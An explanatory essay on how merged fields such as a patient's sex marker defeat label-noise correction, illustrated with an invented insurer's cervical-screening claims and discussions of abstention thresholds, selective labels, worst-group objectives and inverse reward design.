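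Outside such experiments, T has to be estimated. Patrini and colleagues take "perfect examples", cases that certainly belong to a class, and check which labels those cases tend to get. They assume that errors affect every member of a class at the same rate. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that the chance of an error often depends on the individual case. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), methods that estimate T did much worse when errors depended on the case in this way.

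### Why the correction fails for a merged field

The noise model takes for granted that each patient has one true value. Let z stand for the facts about a patient, including legal marker, anatomy, hormone levels and gender identity. The field holds s = g(z), where g is whatever rule or habit turns those facts into one letter. A decision about cervical screening needs only one part of z, but two men can differ in that part and have the same letter:

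$$g(\text{marker M, no cervix}) = g(\text{marker M, cervix}) = \text{M}$$

Any rule that uses only s must treat the two men alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

A designer could try to keep the noise model by making anatomy the true class and treating M as a noisy label for "no cervix". A matrix exists for this and could correct a total, such as the number of people due for screening. But if the record contains no other information, the matrix gives every man recorded as M the same small probability of having a cervix. The laboratory would need another matrix, because its tests depend on hormones. Most of the errors would also affect transgender men, which violates the assumption that everyone with a cervix is mislabelled at the same rate.

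*Arbor* (2026), a paper on image labels, examines what can be inferred from a broad label about the narrower classes inside it. Suppose people label some pictures of sparrows "sparrow" and others just "bird". If q is the share of sparrows labelled "bird", a program can recover the probability that a picture shows a sparrow by dividing the probability of the label "sparrow" by 1 − q. If every sparrow is labelled "bird", 1 − q is zero and the division is impossible. Likewise, if every clinic records transgender men with a cervix only as M, a program cannot use this method to recover the probability that a patient belongs to that group.

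Even categories published by experts have such gaps. In *One Scale, Four Texts*, Rovai and Rovai (2026) turned four guidelines for grading diabetic eye disease into rules and checked them against 1.4 billion possible combinations of findings. Three of the guidelines prescribe an action, and each of those three leaves some eyes without a category, even on the most generous reading. For example, the English guideline has no category for an eye with a fatty deposit outside the centre of the retina and no other sign of disease.

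The researchers also applied the guidelines to photographs. In one collection, the English text and a 2017 version of the international scale led to different referral decisions for 153 of the 570 eyes that could be decided under both. This assumed that none of the retinas was swollen, which an ordinary photograph can't show. Without that assumption, only 147 eyes could be decided under both texts, and the decisions were the same for all of them. The disagreement therefore depended on a fact missing from the data. Even so, models trained on labels from one text matched those labels on 75% to 85% of the images where the two texts' labels differed.

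### A hypothetical year of claims

The following invented numbers illustrate the effect of the objective. An insurer receives 100,000 claims for cervical screening, 300 of them for patients marked M. Of those 300, 240 are valid and 60 are billing errors. A wrong denial costs $400, including the harm to the patient, a wrong payment costs $150, and a review costs $20. Assume that reviewers are always right and that the insurer handles the other 99,700 claims correctly.

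| Policy for the 300 claims | Mistakes | Cost | Accuracy over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny all | 240 wrong denials | $96,000 | 99.76% |
| Pay all | 60 wrong payments | $9,000 | 99.94% |
| Review all | None | $6,000 | 100% |

Denying all 300 costs 16 times as much as reviewing them, but a system that denies them is still 99.76% accurate. A manager who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to change it.

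The ranking also depends on whose costs the objective includes. A wrongly denied patient may pay the bill and never complain. If the insurer counts less than $25 of the $400, denying everything becomes the cheapest option for the insurer, and a more accurate model would not fix that.

### When to pay, deny or review

C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for systems that can decline to decide in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states his rule for the case where the penalty is 1 for every mistake and c for declining, with c less than a half. The system should decline whenever its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less.

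The insurer's two mistakes have different costs, so it needs two thresholds. Let p be the probability that a claim is a billing error. Paying then costs 150p on average, denying costs 400(1 − p), and a review always costs 20. Paying is cheaper than a review when:

$$150p < 20, \text{ so } p < 0.133$$

Denying is cheaper than a review when:

$$400(1-p) < 20, \text{ so } p > 0.95$$

The insurer should review a claim when p is between the two thresholds. With 60 errors in 300 claims, p is 0.2, so paying costs $30 per claim, denying costs $320 and reviewing costs $20. Paying and denying cost the same when p is 0.727, so an insurer with no reviewers should pay any claim with a lower p.

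Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that Chow's rule does not require exact probabilities. The insurer only has to know whether p is above or below each threshold, so a rough estimate is enough to send these claims to review.

### Learning from past denials

Suppose that the insurer has been denying all 300 claims and now trains a model on its decisions. Patients and clinics got only 12 of the 240 wrong denials overturned. The other 228 stay in the data as billing errors, along with the 60 real ones, so the model's estimate is:

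$$p = \frac{228 + 60}{300} = 0.96$$

This estimate is above 0.95, so the system denies every claim without a review. The system applies Chow's rule correctly, but to a probability that should be 0.2. Four more successful appeals would have lowered the estimate to 0.947 and sent the claims to review. Hoagland and colleagues found that clinics resubmitted 32.4% of denied preventive claims. If clinics had won appeals on that share of the wrong denials, the estimate would have been 0.74.

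This part of the problem is label noise, because each claim is either valid or not. Of the 240 valid claims, 228 are labeled as errors, so T(valid, error) is 0.95 and T(valid, valid) is 0.05. Only 4% of claims are labeled valid in the data, and dividing 0.04 by 0.05 gives the true share of 80%. But the insurer can't learn the 0.05 from its own decisions, because twelve overturned denials could mean 240 valid claims with a 5% success rate on appeal, or 12 valid claims that all succeeded. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) makes the general point that error rates cannot be determined from noisy data without further assumptions.

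Even with the right rate, the corrected figure would be imprecise, because each successful appeal counts for 20 claims. With eight successes instead of 12, the estimated share of valid claims would fall from 80% to 53%. Methods such as the one in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) estimate T from noisy data under extra assumptions. One assumption is that every valid claim has the same chance of a successful appeal, which is unlikely if only some clinics know the override codes.

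Past decisions can also determine which outcomes anyone sees, a problem known as selective labels. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), while others can leave it normal, so the diagnosis merges cases that a model could detect with cases that it could not. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test. If a patient's ECG is normal, they usually order the test only when something else worries them, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease that the ECG doesn't show. With the probabilities in the researchers' simulation, selection for testing multiplies the odds of undetectable disease by about six among patients with the least suspicious ECGs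 and leaves the odds unchanged among those with the most suspicious ECGs.

The researchers then trained three models on real patients who had been tested. Given one patient who needed a procedure to restore blood flow and one who didn't, the models gave the first a higher score 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked those who had a serious heart event within 30 days above those who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Part of the drop may be due to measuring a different outcome. For a cleaner comparison, they trained separate models on different forms of the condition, using another group of tested patients. Models trained on forms visible on an ECG scored 68% to 71% among the untested, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 31%. Narrowing the label helped because it removed cases the input could not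 reveal.

*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) describes a worse version of the problem. When doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. Researchers commonly assume that the doctors were right, and a model trained on that assumption can repeat their mistakes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' judgments of the missing outcomes. An insurer has an easier problem because it can ask the clinic whether a denied claim was valid.

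### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Assumption | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise correction | Each case has one true value, and someone can estimate the error rates | Checking a sample of records | It cannot separate people who share a value |
| More categories | The new values match what decisions need | New forms and software, with fewer cases per value | A merged field stays merged |
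| Recording the needed attribute | Patients will answer, and staff will update the answer | Staff time and privacy | Entries are empty or out of date |
| Abstention | Estimated probabilities are roughly right | Reviews and delays | Confident mistakes never reach a reviewer |
| Worst-group objective | Groups and outcomes are correct in the data | Some average accuracy | Past denials can make more denials look right |
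| Keeping several labels | Users know what each label means | More complex training and testing | Someone combines answers to different questions |
| Uncertainty over the objective | A good objective is among the candidates | Caution, and questions for the designers | A missing attribute looks like random error |

### Recording what the decision needs

The newer clinical fields can record directly whether a patient has a cervix, which adding a value such as X would not tell the insurer. Suppose staff have recorded a cervix for 120 of the 240 patients with valid claims, and the insurer pays those claims automatically. Of the remaining 180 claims, 60 are errors, so p is 0.33 and the insurer should still review them. Reviewing them costs $3,600 instead of $6,000. The saving recurs each time the 120 patients are screened, because the record stays on file, while a review may settle only one claim.

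If patients can declare the attribute themselves, some people might abuse the system. A patient has little to gain from screening for an organ he does not have, but a dishonest clinic could bill for tests it never did. Under Chow's rule, paying without review remains the cheapest policy as long as fewer than 13.3% of the declared claims are false. With 120 genuine claims, that allows 18 false ones. The insurer could check a small random sample to see whether abuse was near that level, without demanding proof from every patient.

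Another option is to keep several labels for the same patient. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, propose this for cases where labellers disagree. In the weak version, researchers collect many labels and then combine them into one, often by majority vote. In the strong version, they keep all the labels through training or testing. Basile and colleagues also want labellers to have a "none of these" option and a way to report that the list is inadequate. They acknowledge that the approach costs more, that standard training methods may not suit it, and that a model is harder to score when there is no single right answer.

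This approach fits disputes such as the grading of tumour slides, where experts look at the same thing and often disagree. A patient's sex markers, however, may record different facts. If a transgender man has an M for his legal marker, an M for his identity and an F for his anatomy, a majority vote gives M and discards the one entry that matters for the screening decision. The strong version avoids this if each label keeps its source and purpose.

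### Who waits for a review

Sending unclear claims to a person would put all the delays in the example on patients marked M. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to abstention in lending and criminal justice in *Unequal Uncertainty*. Models' predictions tend to be less certain for under-represented groups, so members of those groups are sent to slower manual review more often. The researchers argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the same threshold applies to everyone.

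Abstention rates can be similar across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models of students' learning abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender. But sex did not trigger those abstentions, whereas in the claims example the conflict between the M and the procedure triggers the review.

The objective can include the delay as a cost. If waiting costs each patient with a valid claim an amount d, reviewing everything costs $6,000 + 240d, while paying everything costs $9,000. The two are equal when d is $12.50. If the wait costs each of these patients more than that, the insurer should pay all 300 claims and accept the 60 mistakes. This is the strongest argument against routine review in the example, and it supports paying the claims rather than denying them.

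Sargeant and colleagues prefer what they call selective friction, in which the human decision-maker always sees the model's prediction, with a warning when it is uncertain. They think this is easier to defend legally but are unsure whether it improves decisions. Selective friction would work badly with the trained model in the example, because an estimate of 0.96 might not trigger a warning, and a clerk who saw it could be swayed by the mistake that the review should catch. Their credit and reoffending cases also concern future events, which neither a reviewer nor a model can observe, whereas a claims reviewer can phone the clinic.

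Institutions can also misuse abstention. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that some may deliberately defer people they would rather not serve. One safeguard would be a deadline after which the insurer pays automatically. At p = 0.2, an unreviewed payment costs $30 on average, only $10 more than a review.

Abstention works only if the system can detect the cases it is likely to get wrong. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that ambiguous cases could plausibly have more than one label, while novel ones resemble little or nothing in the training data. A claim with an M beside a screening code is neither ambiguous nor novel, because the training data include years of denials for such claims. *Multiple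 Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for each class. Raising the threshold for denial from 0.95 to 0.97 would send the 300 claims to review, but the insurer would need a reason to distrust the estimate before making that change.

Language models may not report that a category is missing even when they are free to do so. Rovai and Rovai gave several models descriptions of eyes that fit none of a guideline's categories, and told them to apply the guideline exactly as written. Claude Haiku 4.5, with extended reasoning off, still chose a category in 12 of 13 cases. Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning on, did not choose a category in any of the 13. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose one in two cases, but in five when the researchers asked it to act as an experienced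 grader. The instructions for an automated claims reviewer could therefore affect how often it reports that no category fits.

### Small groups and the worst-served patients

A group of 300 claims is large enough to give a useful estimate of p because the decision doesn't need much precision. If the insurer reviews 30 of them at random, for $600, and finds six errors, a standard 95% interval for p runs from about 0.10 to 0.37. That is too wide to choose between paying and reviewing, but it rules out denying, which would require a p above 0.95. A sample of ten with two errors would also rule out denying, with an interval of about 0.06 to 0.51. The sample has to include denials that nobody appealed, or it will repeat the bias in the training data.

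*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that abstention based on a model's confidence affects small subgroups most. Its method decides uncertain cases in a small group by consistency with the broader groups its members belong to, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every fixed answer. This makes sense when the small group resembles the broader ones. But if an insurer treated men with a cervix as part of the broader group of men, it would bring back the assumption that caused the denials.

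A worst-group objective tries to make results as good as possible for the group with the worst results. If the insurer denies all 300 claims, its decisions are 99.76% accurate overall but only 20% accurate for patients marked M. An objective that scored this group separately would reveal the problem, provided that the outcomes were correct. But if the insurer's own past decisions are used as the correct answers, denying all 300 appears 96% accurate. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) finds a related flaw in comparing groups using only the people a system accepted.

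Some objectives can be computed without knowing who belongs to which group. Conditional value at risk, for example, averages the losses of whichever cases turn out worst. In the example, denying all 300 claims costs an average of 96 cents per claim across all 100,000, but $320 per claim among the worst 0.3%. Paying all 300 would reduce the average among the worst 0.3% to $30.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) examines this measure when some outcomes are missing, and calculates the range of risks that the observed outcomes allow instead of a single number. Similarly, the insurer knows that 12 of its 300 denials were wrong but has not checked the other 288, so the total cost of wrong denials could be between $4,800 and $120,000. *Hidden Tails* also ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty observing each would remove for its cost, which could help an insurer choose which denials to review. The ranking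 cannot show whether the insurer should count the patient's $400.

### Uncertainty about the objective itself

The remedies so far assume that the designers know what they want and lack good data. But designers can also write down the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a system should treat its stated objective as evidence of what its designer wanted. They call the stated objective a proxy. They assume that a designer tends to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour in the situations they had in mind:

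$$P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{true objective}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{true value of the resulting behaviour})$$

The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing the proxy. The system works backwards from the proxy to a range of possible true objectives. If two of these objectives would have led to the same behaviour in those situations, the proxy can't show which one the designer meant.

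In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to cross a map of dirt and grass, and forgets that it might meet lava. A robot that follows the engineer's objective literally may drive through the lava. The alternative robot infers that this objective gives no information about lava, because the original map had none. It goes around the lava because it considers several possible objectives and plans for the worst of them.

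This work did not test insurance claims, but its reasoning also applies to them. The rules "deny cervical screening to patients marked M" and "deny it to patients without a cervix" produce the same decisions for patients whose marker matches their anatomy, who may be the only patients the designer had in mind. The rules conflict for a transgender man who is marked M and has a cervix. A cautious system would ask for more information in his case.

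One experiment comes close to the problem of fixed categories. The researchers first gave the robot raw measurements of the ground, then only the output of a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, so lava had to appear as one of the three. All the methods did worse with the classifier's output, partly because the classifier could label a lava square as the target before the robot evaluated it. An M beside a screening code likewise leaves out whatever would distinguish the man from other men, so the software has little evidence that he is an exception.

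Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as lava. For an insurer, it could mean reviewing every unusual claim and delaying them all. They also don't expect the method to work well unless the true objective, or something close to it, is among the possibilities the system considers. If the software doesn't represent anatomy, "deny patients without a cervix" cannot be one of those possibilities.

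*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses this second limit. In its example, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup near the table, but none of the robot's available objectives includes distance from the table. An ordinary learning method would pick the objective that best explained the push, even if it explained it poorly. The paper's method also estimates how well each objective explains the push. It models the person as choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost depends on the objective being considered. A high β means that the person's actions fit that objective closely, and a β near zero means that they look random. If β stays low for every objective, that is evidence that the robot's list of objectives is missing something.

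In a claims system, successful appeals would serve the same purpose as the push. If they keep coming from patients marked M whose anatomy called for the procedure, and no available objective explains them, the designers should look for a missing attribute. Bobu and colleagues warn, though, that a system may mistake this kind of misfit for slight noise in human behavior, and may need much more human input to tell the two apart. In the example, the insurer sees only 12 successful appeals against 300 denials, few enough to be mistaken for clerical errors. Reviewing a random 30 denials would turn up about 24 valid claims, which would be much harder to dismiss.
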